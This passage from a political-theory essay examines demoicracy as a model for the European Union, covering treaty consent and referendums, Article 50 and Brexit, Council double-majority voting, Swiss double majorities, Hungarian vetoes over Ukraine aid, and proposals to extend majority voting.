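- economic inequalities between peoples should work to the greatest benefit of the poorest people.

The last of these is the difference principle, which Rawls himself declined to apply between peoples. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig argue that the EU roughly satisfied it, because poorer members grew faster than richer ones until 2007, with Latvia's growth peaking at 11 per cent. Latvia's economy then shrank by about 14 per cent in 2009. The earlier growth shows that poor members gained a great deal in a boom, but not that the Union's rules were arranged for their benefit.

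In this model a people may lose ordinary votes if it accepted majority voting when it joined. This can be legitimate without the peoples forming one European people. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's first principle only forbids changing the basic rules by a majority procedure that a people has not accepted, so the peoples could agree unanimously to let later amendments pass by majority. Schütze reads the model more strictly, as requiring unanimity for every change to the basic rules, and Cheneval and Schimmelfennig do write that each people may veto the union's further development.

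Schütze would have them do that. In his republican federalism, the peoples found the union unanimously, but a European people gradually forms alongside them, and each person belongs to both. Amendments would need a majority of the member peoples and a majority of the European people, acting for instance through the European Parliament. Similarly, a change to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of all voters and a majority of the cantons. Schütze also argues, though the other theorists would disagree, that peoples govern together only when a majority of them can decide. In his view, a unanimous founding and a right to leave don't make a union a demoicracy, because a league of states can have both.

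| Model | Who founds the union? | Who changes its basic rules? | Who may leave? | What may majorities decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third way (Nicolaïdis) | The peoples jointly | All peoples, unanimously | Any people, from the whole or from parts | As little as possible |
| Republican intergovernmentalism (Bellamy) | Governments acting for their peoples | All peoples, unanimously, with opt-outs | Any people | Matters from which every people gains |
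| Multilateral democracy (Cheneval and Schimmelfennig) | The peoples, unanimously | All peoples, unless they have agreed on another rule | Any people | Ordinary laws, if representatives of peoples and of citizens both agree |
| Republican federalism (Schütze) | The peoples, unanimously | A majority of peoples and of the European people | Any people | Ordinary laws and amendments |

The main practical disagreement is about amendments. Schütze objects that under unanimity a single member that benefits from the existing rules can stop all the others from changing them. Decisions on new members raise the same problem. In December 2023 the leaders of the member states needed a consensus to open membership talks with Ukraine, but the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed the talks. He left the room while the other 26 agreed to open them, and his government then held up the next stage.

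One objection is that a people that joined one kind of union might find that the others had turned it into a different kind. Schütze replies that it could still leave. But a country in the position of Greece in 2015 might have to accept almost any amendment, so the right to leave can replace the veto only for peoples that could leave without severe harm.

In his later writings, Habermas gives each founder of the Union two roles, as a future citizen of the Union and as a member of a people that already has a constitution worth keeping. This explains why the same person might want both a Parliament of citizens and a Council of states. In 2001 he had called instead for a "state of nation-states". Schütze objects that individuals are still the only founders on this account, so Habermas has trouble explaining how a national majority that votes to leave the Union can take with it the citizens who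 voted to stay.

The American philosopher James Bohman would disperse power among many institutions and communities, linked by public debate across borders. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig doubt that such debate exists outside political and administrative elites, and ask what happens when it produces no agreement. The Swiss jurist Samantha Besson would loosen the tie between a demos and its territory, so that national institutions also had to consider foreigners affected by their decisions. Both proposals increase the number of people who should be heard, but they give less guidance on who may amend a treaty or leave the union.

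### How peoples have given their consent

On 2 June 1992, 50.7 per cent of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, a margin of fewer than 50,000 votes. All twelve members had to ratify the treaty, so the Danish vote legally blocked it. The other governments did not want to renegotiate. At a summit in Edinburgh that December, they confirmed or granted Danish exemptions in four areas: the single currency, defence, cooperation on justice and policing, and Union citizenship. They put these in a decision that left the treaty unchanged, so the other countries did not have to ratify it again. In May 1993 the Danes approved the treaty with 57 per cent of the vote.

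Denmark has kept control of its exemptions. Voters refused the euro in 2000 and declined to loosen the exemption on justice in 2015. In June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two-thirds voted to give up the exemption on defence. Denmark's case is the best evidence for Bellamy's view that a union can fit its demands to each people. But Denmark obtained its terms because it was already a member with a veto. Countries that joined in 2004 or later had to promise to adopt the euro eventually, so the Union does not offer all its peoples the same flexibility.

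On 29 May 2005, 55 per cent of French voters rejected a treaty establishing a constitution for Europe. Three days later 62 per cent of Dutch voters did the same, in the first national referendum of modern Dutch history. Spanish voters had already approved the treaty, and voters in Luxembourg did so in July. The member governments then gave up the constitution, but in 2007 they signed the Lisbon Treaty, which kept most of its institutional reforms without the constitutional name and symbols. The French and Dutch parliaments ratified it without new referendums.

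This procedure can be defended on the grounds that parliaments also represent their peoples, and that Nicolas Sarkozy told French voters before his election as president in 2007 that he would take this route. But if a government can choose the method of consent after seeing the result of the last vote, it partly controls the people's constituent power.

Ireland was the only country to hold a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty. Its Supreme Court had ruled in 1987 that a treaty that changes the essential scope of the European Communities needs an amendment to the Irish constitution, and only voters can approve one. In June 2008, 53 per cent voted No. The other governments promised that every state would keep a member of the Commission and that the treaty would not affect Irish rules on abortion, taxation or military neutrality. In October 2009, 67 per cent voted Yes.

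The Irish had also voted twice on the Nice Treaty, in 2001 and 2002. Critics said that the Union repeated referendums until it got the answer it wanted. The change in the rules for the Commission is some evidence against that, since one small people obtained it for all 27 member states. Still, a No to a treaty has often led to negotiation, while no government has ever repeated a vote because the answer was Yes.

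The governments have also found a way round the veto. When Britain refused a treaty change on budget rules in December 2011, 25 of the 27 states signed a separate treaty that would take effect once twelve euro countries had ratified it. Irish voters approved this one in May 2012, but they could decide only whether Ireland would take part. Nicolaïdis criticised the governments for bypassing the unanimity rule. Schütze goes further than the governments did, arguing that since every state may withdraw, a majority could withdraw together and found a new Union without the others.

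The idea has returned in recent debates about admitting Ukraine and other countries. In September 2023 twelve experts convened by the French and German governments proposed a supplementary treaty among willing states in case unanimity on reform proved impossible. In November the European Parliament voted 291 to 274 for a convention on treaty reforms that would replace many national vetoes. A simple majority of national leaders could have called the convention, but a year later they had not voted on it.

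### Deficits at home

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig measured the EU against their principles and found that its common institutions met them fairly well. They found larger deficits in the member states, and treaty ratification is one of their main examples. Some constitutions require a binding referendum on certain treaties. In other countries the government or parliament can call one, and some of these votes are only advisory. Germany and Belgium ratify through parliament alone.

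Cheneval and Schimmelfennig argue that a referendum gives citizens no right to decide if the government can choose whether to hold it. It gives the government another political tool, and voters tend to use it to judge the government instead of the treaty. In a shorter account for the London School of Economics, they add that countries vote at different times, which also distorts the result. In 2009, for example, the Irish voted when almost every other state had finished ratifying, so they were under far more pressure than a country that votes early.

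They find similar unevenness elsewhere. A minister in the Council can speak for a people only if the national parliament controls what the minister does there, and most parliaments had little power to do so. Belgium changed its constitution to let other EU citizens vote in local elections only in 1998, after the Commission had taken it to the Court of Justice.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2013) published a revised version of the argument as *The case for demoicracy in the European Union*. The earlier paper calls its evaluation a first attempt, and its result follows partly from the standard it applies. If the lack of a European people is not a fault, much of the usual criticism of the EU no longer applies, and the remaining faults are more likely to be national. The euro crisis makes the EU's central institutions look more at fault. But the point about ratification does not depend on this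 evaluation, since any theory that gives constituent power to the peoples needs a fair way to find out what they want.

The pressure on the last country to ratify a treaty is hard to correct, because a uniform European rule on referendums would violate Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's first principle, which leaves each people free to choose its constitutional procedures. The states could at least ratify at the same time, which would reduce that pressure while leaving each free to choose its own procedure.

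### Article 50 and the British exit

Until 2009 the European treaties had no clause on leaving. Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, voted in 1982 to leave the European Communities and left in 1985, only after all ten member states had ratified a treaty allowing it. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, introduced by the Lisbon Treaty, now lets a member state decide to withdraw according to its own constitution. Once it notifies the European Council, it and the Union have two years to negotiate the terms. Membership then ends with or without an agreement, unless all the other members consent to an extension.

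In June 2016, 52 per cent of British voters chose to leave the European Union, though majorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland voted to stay. The UK Supreme Court ruled the following January that the government needed an act of Parliament before it could give notice, but not the consent of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The government gave notice in March 2017. The House of Commons rejected the withdrawal agreement three times in 2019, the other member states extended the deadline three times, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

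During the negotiations, a group of mostly Scottish politicians asked the courts whether Britain could still revoke its notice to leave. The Council and the Commission argued that it would need the agreement of all the other members, because a state might otherwise give notice to win concessions, withdraw it and start again. The Court of Justice ruled in *Wightman* in December 2018 that a state may revoke its notice alone and stay on unchanged terms, as long as the withdrawal agreement has not entered into force and the negotiating period has not ended. The state must decide by its own constitutional procedure, and the revocation must be unequivocal and unconditional.

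The judges reasoned that since no state can be forced to join the Union, none can be forced to leave. Schütze replies that the second claim does not follow from the first, and he has a logical point, since a club may need my consent to admit me but not to expel me. But the ruling fits Weiler's idea of renewable consent better than a rule letting the other 27 states refuse to let Britain stay. Under that rule, a people that had changed its mind would have depended on their goodwill.

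Britain's departure from the European Union shows that a member can leave, though at considerable economic cost. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes that leaving will lower productivity by 4 per cent in the long run. In 2025 economists including Nicholas Bloom estimated that it had already reduced national output by 6 to 8 per cent. Such estimates depend on guesses about how Britain would have done had it stayed. Britain was unusually well placed to leave, because it was one of the largest members and had its own currency.

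Olsen and Rostbøll (2017), in *Why withdrawal from the European Union is undemocratic*, reject the position, shared by all four models, that one people should be able to leave by its own decision. One reason to doubt this position is that others also have a stake in the decision. More than three million citizens of other member states lived in Britain in 2016, and most of them had no vote in the referendum.

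Britain's departure also harmed some of its own citizens. One British woman, who had lived in France since 1984, could not vote in the referendum because British law then excluded citizens who had lived abroad for more than fifteen years. When Britain left, she also lost her vote in French local elections. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that she had automatically lost her Union citizenship as a result of Britain's decision. Her case illustrates Schütze's objection to Habermas that a people enters and takes part in the Union both as a state and as citizens, but leaves only as a state.

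These hardships are a reason to give outsiders a say over the terms of leaving, but they do not show that outsiders should be able to keep a people in the Union against its will. Article 50 provides some say, since the European Parliament must approve any withdrawal agreement. The agreement with Britain protected the residence rights of people who had already moved in either direction, but not the political rights that the woman in France had lost.

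### Is demoicracy a third form?

Nicolaïdis insists that demoicracy differs in kind from both a league of states and a federation. The political theorist Miriam Ronzoni questions this in *The European Union as a demoicracy* (2017). She grants that demoicracy has its own aim, to protect each people's freedom from domination while letting them govern together, but argues that this aim does not lead to a third kind of institution. Demoicracy becomes a particular way of running a league if a people is free only when it keeps ultimate control over common decisions, and a particular type of federation if peoples need a strong common authority to protect them from one another. She concludes that demoicrats must choose between the two.

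The literature has not settled these questions. According to the Federal Trust's *From UPO to EU Democracy* (2022), scholars of several disciplines and nationalities appear to agree that nobody can define the EU. Duchac reviews the research in *The European Union as a Demoicracy* and concludes that demoicracy still lacks a complete theory and that few studies examine how its principles work in practice.

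Nicolaïdis mainly replies that both alternatives, league and federation, presuppose a single people. This explains why the aim of demoicracy is different, but Ronzoni already accepts that it is. Cheneval answers her more directly. In his model, the peoples decide on membership and basic rules, as in a league, and majorities make ordinary laws, as in a federation, so a union need not choose one form for every question. Schütze concedes most of the objection. He accepts that demoicracy is federal and denies only that a federation must be a state with one sovereign people.

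Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "federation". A right to leave is unusual in a federal state, but some have one. Ethiopia's constitution of 1995 gives its nations and peoples a right to secede. In the federation of Saint Kitts and Nevis, 62 per cent of voters on Nevis chose independence in 1998, just short of the two-thirds that the constitution requires. The EU is distinctive because it combines a right to leave with laws that are passed by majority and bind individuals directly, and with a national veto over the treaties.

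A conflict over who has the last word is a more serious test of the combination. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a ruling on bond purchases by the European Central Bank. The Commission began proceedings against Germany and dropped them in December 2021, after the German government gave assurances that it respected the primacy of European law. Neither court withdrew its claim to the last word, and the Union carried on. Maduro and Kumm had hoped that leaving the question of final authority open would work this way.

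In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, to which the governing party had irregularly appointed several judges, held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig had welcomed constitutional courts as guardians of their peoples' sovereignty, with the German court as the model. The Polish judges claimed the same role, which raised the question of who should decide whether they deserved it. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Tribunal had breached European law and was not an independent court.

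A union takes a step towards federation if a common court can decide which national institutions speak for a people, but if each state decides for itself, a government that has captured its own courts can claim the protection meant for its people. Ronzoni's objection is strongest in such cases, where compromise has failed and one side must prevail. They are rare enough for the mixture to work most of the time, but a theory of demoicracy still needs a rule for who decides them.

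## How can a union of peoples take binding decisions?

Conflicts over who has the final say are rare, but a union of peoples also needs a voting rule for its everyday laws, and the simplest rules would each let some peoples control the others. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures that ministers use for their votes in 2026. If governments' votes were weighted by population, Germany, France, Italy and Spain could bind the other 23 members, because they have 57.7 per cent of the people. If each government had one vote, the 14 smallest members could outvote the other 13 with less than 12 per cent of the population. If each had a veto, Malta, with 0.13 per cent of the population, could block all the others.

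A veto can change things as well as preserve them, and the outcome when peoples fail to agree usually favours some of them over others. The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia, for example, expire every six months unless all 27 governments renew them, so a single government can end them by refusing. A people that is content to have no agreement can also demand concessions in return for its consent.

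### The Council's double majority

The EU's main answer is to count both peoples and individuals. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, ministers pass about 80 per cent of EU legislation this way. A proposal passes if at least 55 per cent of member states, currently 15 of 27, vote for it and those states have at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. The population test does not apply if fewer than four states vote against the proposal. Proposals that come from neither the Commission nor the High Representative, who runs the Union's foreign policy, need the votes of at least 72 per cent of member states, currently 20.

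The 2026 figures give these results for some possible alliances:

| States voting together | Share of population | Can they pass a law? | Can they block one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy, Spain | 57.7% | No, too few states and too few people | Yes |
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.8% | No | No, because only three states are against |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.0% | No | Yes |
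| The four largest and the eleven smallest | 64.5% | No, just short on population | Yes |
| The thirteen smallest | 9.6% | No | Yes, because only 14 states remain |

The four largest members therefore cannot pass a law alone, but they can block one. The four-state condition matters most for the three largest, which could otherwise block any proposal together but now need a fourth state of any size. The voting rule protects small and large peoples from each other by making laws much easier to block than to pass.

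In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose argued that a country's voting power in an international body should be proportional to the square root of its population, so that all citizens have the same influence. He considered a body in which each country's delegate votes as the majority at home wishes. A citizen affects the outcome only if the vote at home would otherwise be tied and her country's vote then decides the result. If *n* citizens vote independently and are equally likely to go either way, the chance of a tie is roughly √(2/(π*n*)), which is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. Giving larger countries more power by the same factor offsets their citizens' lower chance of breaking a tie. Germany has about 145 times as many people as Malta, so on this argument it should have about 12 times the power.

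Poland demanded such a system in 2007 under the slogan "the square root or death". It stood to lose from the new rules, because the old ones gave it 27 votes to Germany's 29. The other governments refused. Penrose's assumption that citizens vote independently is doubtful, since people in one country read the same news and follow the same parties. The argument still shows that giving countries votes in proportion to population is not the only way to treat citizens equally when they vote through their governments.

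### Parliament, and the matters that need everyone

Most laws also need the consent of the European Parliament. The treaties give each country at least six seats and at most 96, and the larger a country is, the more people each of its members represents. Germany has 96 of the current 720 seats and Malta has six, so a German member represents about 870,000 people and a Maltese member about 96,000. The four largest countries together hold 314 seats, or 44 per cent, so they could not pass a law in the Parliament on their own even if their members voted as national blocs. Members seldom vote that way, because they sit with similar parties from other countries, and a Dutch Green usually votes with a German Green.

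In its 2009 Lisbon ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the Parliament's unequal distribution of seats as proof that it does not represent a single European people. A demoicrat can agree without seeing this as a fault, because the unequal seats keep small peoples from disappearing among the large ones. Schimmelfennig (2010), in *The normative origins of democracy in the European Union*, describes the Parliament and the Council as two chambers of one legislature with roughly equal power. The Parliament gained that power fairly recently. Under the 1957 treaty, its predecessor could only give opinions on legislation.

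The governments have kept unanimity for foreign and defence policy, most taxation, the Union's revenue and long-term budget, the admission of new members, and parts of social security, family law and police cooperation. The Parliament has little say in several of these fields, especially foreign policy. Even where the treaties allow a majority vote, ministers often keep negotiating until nobody objects. This habit goes back to 1965, when France under Charles de Gaulle boycotted the Council for seven months, partly to prevent a planned move to majority voting. In the "Luxembourg compromise" of January 1966, the French insisted that when a country's very important interests were at stake, talks must continue until everyone agreed. The other five governments never accepted this as law, but they mostly followed it for nearly two decades.

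### Voters and cantons in Switzerland

Switzerland has long required changes to its constitution to win a majority of both voters and cantons. Six of the 26 cantons have only half a vote each, so a change needs at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes.

On 29 November 2020, the Swiss voted on the Responsible Business Initiative. It would have required companies based in Switzerland to check that they and the firms they control respected human rights and environmental standards abroad, and made them liable in Swiss courts for harm those firms caused. It won 50.7 per cent of the popular vote but failed because it carried only eight and a half cantons. Only one earlier initiative, on protecting tenants and consumers in 1955, had won the popular vote but lost the cantons. In 2002, by contrast, a proposal to tighten asylum law carried twelve and a half cantons but failed because 50.1 per cent of voters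 rejected it.

The 2020 result shows that the Swiss rule gives extra protection to cantons, whether or not they belong to a linguistic minority. Five of the six mainly French-speaking cantons voted for the initiative, as did Zurich, Bern and Italian-speaking Ticino. Most of the cantons that defeated it are German-speaking, and many are small. Uri has about 37,000 inhabitants and Zurich more than 1.5 million, so in the cantonal count a vote in Uri carries about forty times as much weight as one in Zurich. Critics, particularly on the left, called for a reform, but that would itself need a majority of the cantons. The losing side accepted the defeat, and a milder law that parliament had prepared as an alternative took effect instead.

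Switzerland interests demoicratic theorists because it contradicts the idea that democracy needs a culturally uniform people. It has four national languages, its cantons are older than the federation, and people become Swiss by becoming citizens of a commune and a canton. Ordinary laws need a majority in both chambers of parliament, one representing the population and the other the cantons. This resembles Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's principle that citizens and peoples have equal rights in making laws. Schütze would like the EU to amend its treaties in a similar way.

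The Swiss cantons did not all consent to this order, however. It followed a short civil war in 1847, in which the Protestant-led majority defeated a league of Catholic cantons. Fifteen and a half cantons approved the constitution of 1848 and six and a half rejected it, but it bound them all. No canton has a right to leave. Switzerland would not qualify as a demoicracy under Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's first principle, which lets each people decide on its own entry and exit. Switzerland is good evidence that people who speak different languages can accept defeat under a double majority. It is weaker evidence that Danes and Greeks would do the same, because the Swiss had shared an army, a currency and national parties for generations.

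### Going ahead without everyone

Some peoples can also act together without the others, which scholars call differentiated integration. Examples include Denmark's exemptions and the euro, which 21 of the 27 members use. Cheneval and colleagues list it as one of three options when one people's veto becomes unacceptable to the rest. The other two are that the willing peoples found a new union or that the unwilling people leaves.

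The treaties provide a procedure for this, called enhanced cooperation. At least nine states may use the Union's institutions to make laws that bind only themselves, once the Council has concluded that the Union as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable time. The Parliament must usually consent, and the participants must respect the rights of the other states, which may join later. Ministers from all member states may take part in the discussion, but only those from participating states vote. When they decide by qualified majority, a law needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the participating states, representing at least 65 per cent of those states' population.

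Governments first used the procedure in 2010, to set a common rule on which country's law courts should apply when couples of different nationalities divorce. Sweden rejected it because its courts might have had to apply stricter foreign laws, so 14 other states adopted the rule among themselves. Sweden kept its law, and nobody lost much. A European patent was more contentious. Italy and Spain objected because it would use only English, French and German, and the other 25 states went ahead without them. Italy and Spain sued, arguing that the others had avoided the requirement of unanimity, and lost in 2013. Italy joined two years later, but Spain has stayed out. Eleven states also tried to introduce a tax on financial transactions, but since 2013 they have failed to agree on its terms.

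These cases suggest that enhanced cooperation works best when members outside it can keep their own rule with little disruption. It is poorly suited to sanctions. Goods and money move freely within the single market, so if one member kept trading with a sanctioned country, the other 26 would have to police their borders with that member or let goods and money bypass their sanctions.

### Vetoes over Ukraine

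Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the most serious disputes over unanimity have concerned Hungary. Censor.NET's *EU seeks ways to bypass Hungarian and Slovak vetoes on Ukraine support* cites a late-2025 Euronews count of 46 vetoes by member states on 38 issues since 2011. Hungary cast 19 of them, Poland seven and Slovakia two, both in 2025.

Fakty's *Чтобы избежать вето Венгрии* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Hungary was blocking 6.6 billion euros from the fund that repays members for weapons they send to Ukraine. Hungary also declined to sign a statement condemning Russian strikes that had killed 25 people and damaged the EU's mission in Kyiv. Such statements have no legal force, so the other 26 states could issue them in their own names. Decisions about money and sanctions were harder to make without Hungary.

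One solution was to find a different legal basis. In December 2025, the Council stopped treating the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets as a sanction, which all 27 governments had to renew, and adopted it under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and allows a qualified majority. The governments also adopted the phase-out of Russian fossil fuels as trade policy, another field where majorities decide. These choices can be challenged in the Court of Justice, which decides which article applies by looking at a measure's aims and content. On Cheneval's account, a majority may bind a people only if the people accepted majority rule for that kind of decision, and Hungary had accepted it for trade and emergencies. But demoicrats have reason to be uneasy if governments can move a foreign policy question into one of those categories,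 because a people then keeps its veto only as long as the other governments choose not to move the question.

The other solution was enhanced cooperation. The same month, the leaders agreed to borrow 90 billion euros to lend to Ukraine, with 24 states taking part and Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia staying out. Peoples that opposed the loan would not pay for it, which is how Bellamy thinks a union should treat them. But the plan also required a change to the rules for the Union's long-term budget, which every government had to approve. Early in 2026 the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked the loan, although he had agreed to it with the other leaders. *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (Liboreiro, 2026) attributes this to an unrelated dispute with Kyiv over the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil.

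Orbán lost power in April. In August the Dutch government's *Letter to Ms. Kaja Kallas* (2026), addressed to the High Representative, called the loan decision a significant milestone and noted that all 27 states had supported Ukraine at their June summit.

Governments still used the veto as leverage after Orbán left office. In June the Bulgarian prime minister, Rumen Radev, threatened to block a package of sanctions on Russia because it listed Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, and the oil magnate Vagit Alekperov. According to 24 Chasa's *11 държави от ЕС искат край на ветото във външната политика*, the Commission dropped both names and Bulgaria let the package through. The threat worked, but it would probably not appear in a count of vetoes. In September, Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026) reported that Hungary's new government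 was making its support for Ukrainian membership conditional on laws protecting minorities. Ukraine has a Hungarian-speaking minority, and Hungary's foreign minister, Anita Orbán (no relation to the former prime minister), said Kyiv was already working on the changes.

The two Hungarian vetoes differ in whether the demand was related to the decision being blocked. Minority rights are among the conditions for joining the Union, and a Hungarian government has an obvious reason to care about Hungarians abroad. The pipeline had nothing to do with the terms of the loan. Orbán used the others' need for his consent to gain something in a different dispute.

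### Proposals to extend majority voting

Germany has led the campaign for change. Its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, proposed ending unanimity in foreign and security policy before the current legislative term ends, according to the dpa report *Wadephul* (2026). On 1 September 2026, Liboreiro reported that 11 states had sent Kallas a letter on the subject: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. They want governments to cooperate sincerely, stop linking foreign policy decisions to "substantially unrelated" matters, and make more use of constructive abstention, under which a state lets a decision pass, declares that it will not apply it, and agrees not to obstruct it.

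The letter also proposes using a clause in Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, often called the passerelle, or footbridge, which lets national leaders agree unanimously that ministers will decide certain foreign policy questions by qualified majority from then on. The clause excludes military and defence matters. A state could still prevent a vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy", but the 11 want it to give those reasons in detail to help the others find a compromise (Pala, 2026, *11 EU countries call for measures to overcome veto obstruction*). Foreign ministers discussed the letter the next day at an informal meeting in Ireland, where they could not take a decision.

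The change needs unanimity, so opponents can stop it, and Liboreiro notes that people have called this a Catch-22. But unanimity is the right procedure from a demoicratic point of view, because it allows a majority to bind a people only after that people has agreed to majority rule. The 11 states could not have passed their own proposal under the rule they want to extend, since they have 62 per cent of the Union's population but are four states short of the required 15. None of the Baltic states signed, although they are among Ukraine's firmest supporters and had much to gain from removing Hungary's veto.

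It is harder to say whether a government may give up the veto on behalf of its people. The clause in Article 31 requires only the leaders' agreement. The treaties' general passerelle, which covers foreign policy and other fields but again excludes military and defence decisions, gives each national parliament six months to object. Some countries have given their own parliaments a say over the Article 31 clause. After the Lisbon ruling, Germany passed a law that bars its chancellor from agreeing to such a change without the Bundestag's approval.

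### Should majorities decide more?

The case for extending majority voting starts from non-domination. A veto protects a people from the others, but it also gives that people power over them when they depend on a joint decision. Schütze notes that Rousseau linked this kind of power to anarchy in Poland. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the *liberum veto* let a single deputy end a session of the Polish parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Russia and Prussia could cheaply pay deputies to use it. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but its neighbours had already taken part of its territory and soon divided up the rest.

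In Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026), Matthias Goldmann and Alberto Alemanno argue that the EU has a similar weakness, because an outside power needs to win over only one member to neutralise the foreign policy of the other 26. They also dispute the usual claim that the veto protects small states. In their view, large states can insist on their sensitive interests, while small states that want goodwill for other projects give way. Germany, for example, has blocked sanctions on Israeli politicians and trade limits on goods from Israeli settlements.

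The count of vetoes seems to contradict them, since Hungary and Poland lead it and neither is among the four largest states, but it cannot show who gains most from unanimity. It leaves out threats like Bulgaria's and proposals that nobody makes because a large state would refuse them. The absence of the Baltic states from the letter is better evidence of what small countries think, and Liboreiro reports that small members value the veto as a last resort against larger ones. Under the present rule, a few small states can easily be outvoted. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could never block a decision by themselves, while Germany needs only three partners that together have another 17 per cent of the population.

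The main demoicratic argument against majority voting is that peoples will not accept being outvoted by one another, which is also the worry behind the no-demos thesis. The argument is strongest for decisions that risk lives or touch a people's memory of its own past, and weaker for decisions such as how to label food. A people that expects to lose repeatedly may also refuse to hand over further powers. Cheneval and colleagues observe that governments have often avoided this problem in sensitive fields by coordinating national policies without binding laws. This protects each people's autonomy, but a government that ignores the common goals faces few consequences.

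Goldmann and Alemanno go furthest on Germany's own politics. They argue that no German party will challenge the country's support for Israel, although public support for the occupation has fallen sharply, and that being outvoted in Brussels may be the only realistic way to change course. This would use other peoples' votes to break a deadlock within one people. Bellamy would object that Germans should settle the matter themselves, and a German who agreed with the policy would have good reason to feel governed by outsiders. The proposal would also have less effect than it first seems, because Goldmann and Alemanno expect that Germany could still invoke its vital interests to prevent the vote.

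The 11 states' letter offers a smaller improvement that a demoicrat can support more easily. If a government has to state a reason connected with the decision, its people can judge the reason and other peoples can try to address it. Hungary's condition on minority rights would pass this test, but the pipeline would not. The rule would work only if someone enforced it, because a government that wants to trade its consent can usually find a relevant reason to give.

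### When a government speaks poorly for its people

All these arguments assume that a veto belongs to a people and that its government casts it on their behalf. Schimmelfennig made this assumption explicit when he wrote that all the member states must be democratic for the Council's votes to carry democratic authority. Applicants must meet this condition before they join, but the Union has few ways to enforce it afterwards.

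In Hungary, Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority of seats in 2010 and used it to write a new constitution, change the electoral law and bring courts and much of the media under its influence. In 2022 it won 54 per cent of the vote and again took more than two-thirds of the seats. That September, the European Parliament declared that Hungary was no longer a full democracy. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the Council to suspend a state's voting rights for serious and persistent breaches of the Union's values, but only after all the other national leaders have agreed that such a breach exists. The Commission began proceedings against Poland in 2017 and the Parliament did so against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, and the leaders never voted on either case.

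The Union found it easier to withhold Hungary's money than its votes, because withholding money needs only a qualified majority. In December 2022 the Council suspended 6.3 billion euros of Hungary's funds over corruption. The Commission had proposed 7.5 billion, but the governments reduced the sum in a deal under which Hungary lifted its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies. In December 2023 the Commission released about 10 billion euros of other funds the day before the leaders were to decide on membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had made the judicial reforms it required. Goldmann and Alemanno count the release of frozen funds as the most notable concession Orbán won with his veto. If they are right, the veto also weakened the Union's means of protecting Hungarian voters from their own government.

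Outsiders still find it hard to tell whether a people supports its government's veto. In 2025 Orbán's government held a consultation on Ukraine's membership of the EU, and 95 per cent of the participants, who numbered about 2.3 million, answered No. A few months earlier, the main opposition party had held its own poll, in which 58 per cent of roughly a million participants said Yes. Supporters of each side had taken part in their own party's exercise, so neither result shows what Hungarians as a whole wanted. Hungarians could still remove their government, and did so in the election of April 2026. But the new government's conditions for Ukraine suggest that Orbán was not alone in his reluctance about Ukrainian membership.

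Suspending a state's vote punishes its people along with its government, and somebody must first judge that the government no longer represents them. Requiring the national parliament to approve each veto would avoid that judgment, but Orbán's party controlled the Hungarian parliament throughout. Majority voting lets the other states proceed without judging whether any government is democratic, and the outvoted people keeps its seat and its voice. The problem remains, however, because a government its voters no longer control can still cast the deciding vote for a law that binds everyone else.

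## Who counts as a people?

The double majority counts peoples as well as individuals, so it needs a list of peoples, which depends on the criteria used. The EU uses its member states, so Malta, with fewer than 600,000 inhabitants, has its own vote in the Council, while Catalonia, with about eight million, does not.

### Four criteria

Statehood is the easiest criterion to apply, because governments already know which states they recognise. But many borders result more from wars and empires than from their inhabitants' wish to live together. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) gives the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

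Another criterion is whether a group governs itself through its own institutions. Nicolaïdis leans towards this when she looks at where citizens centre their democratic life. But it would also count Scotland and Bavaria, which have their own parliaments, and exclude groups whose state has never allowed them to govern themselves. Defining peoples by language and culture would group Germans with Austrians and divide the Belgians. Mutual trust comes closest to what makes people accept losing a vote, but it is hard to measure and can change within a generation.

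Bellamy combines several of these. He means by a people a group who "regard themselves as forming a political community that is capable of self-government", and asks what such a group needs for its democracy to be legitimate:

- Its members have many important matters to decide together, and over time they have a roughly equal stake in the whole set. Otherwise it would be hard to justify giving them equal votes.
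- They have what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies". They see themselves as one public, share some political principles and hear enough of one another's arguments that politicians must address them all.
- They do not live in closed publics with opposing interests, which would make the same minority lose repeatedly.

On this account, language matters mainly because it helps people argue with one another. But Bellamy's conditions are matters of degree, and he accepts that no existing state fully meets them. Belgium does poorly on the second, since Dutch and French speakers mostly follow different media and vote for different parties, yet it counts as one people in the Council. Bellamy says that groups begin to question whether they should share a state when economic, historical and cultural divisions coincide with territory, but he does not say how much division is too much.

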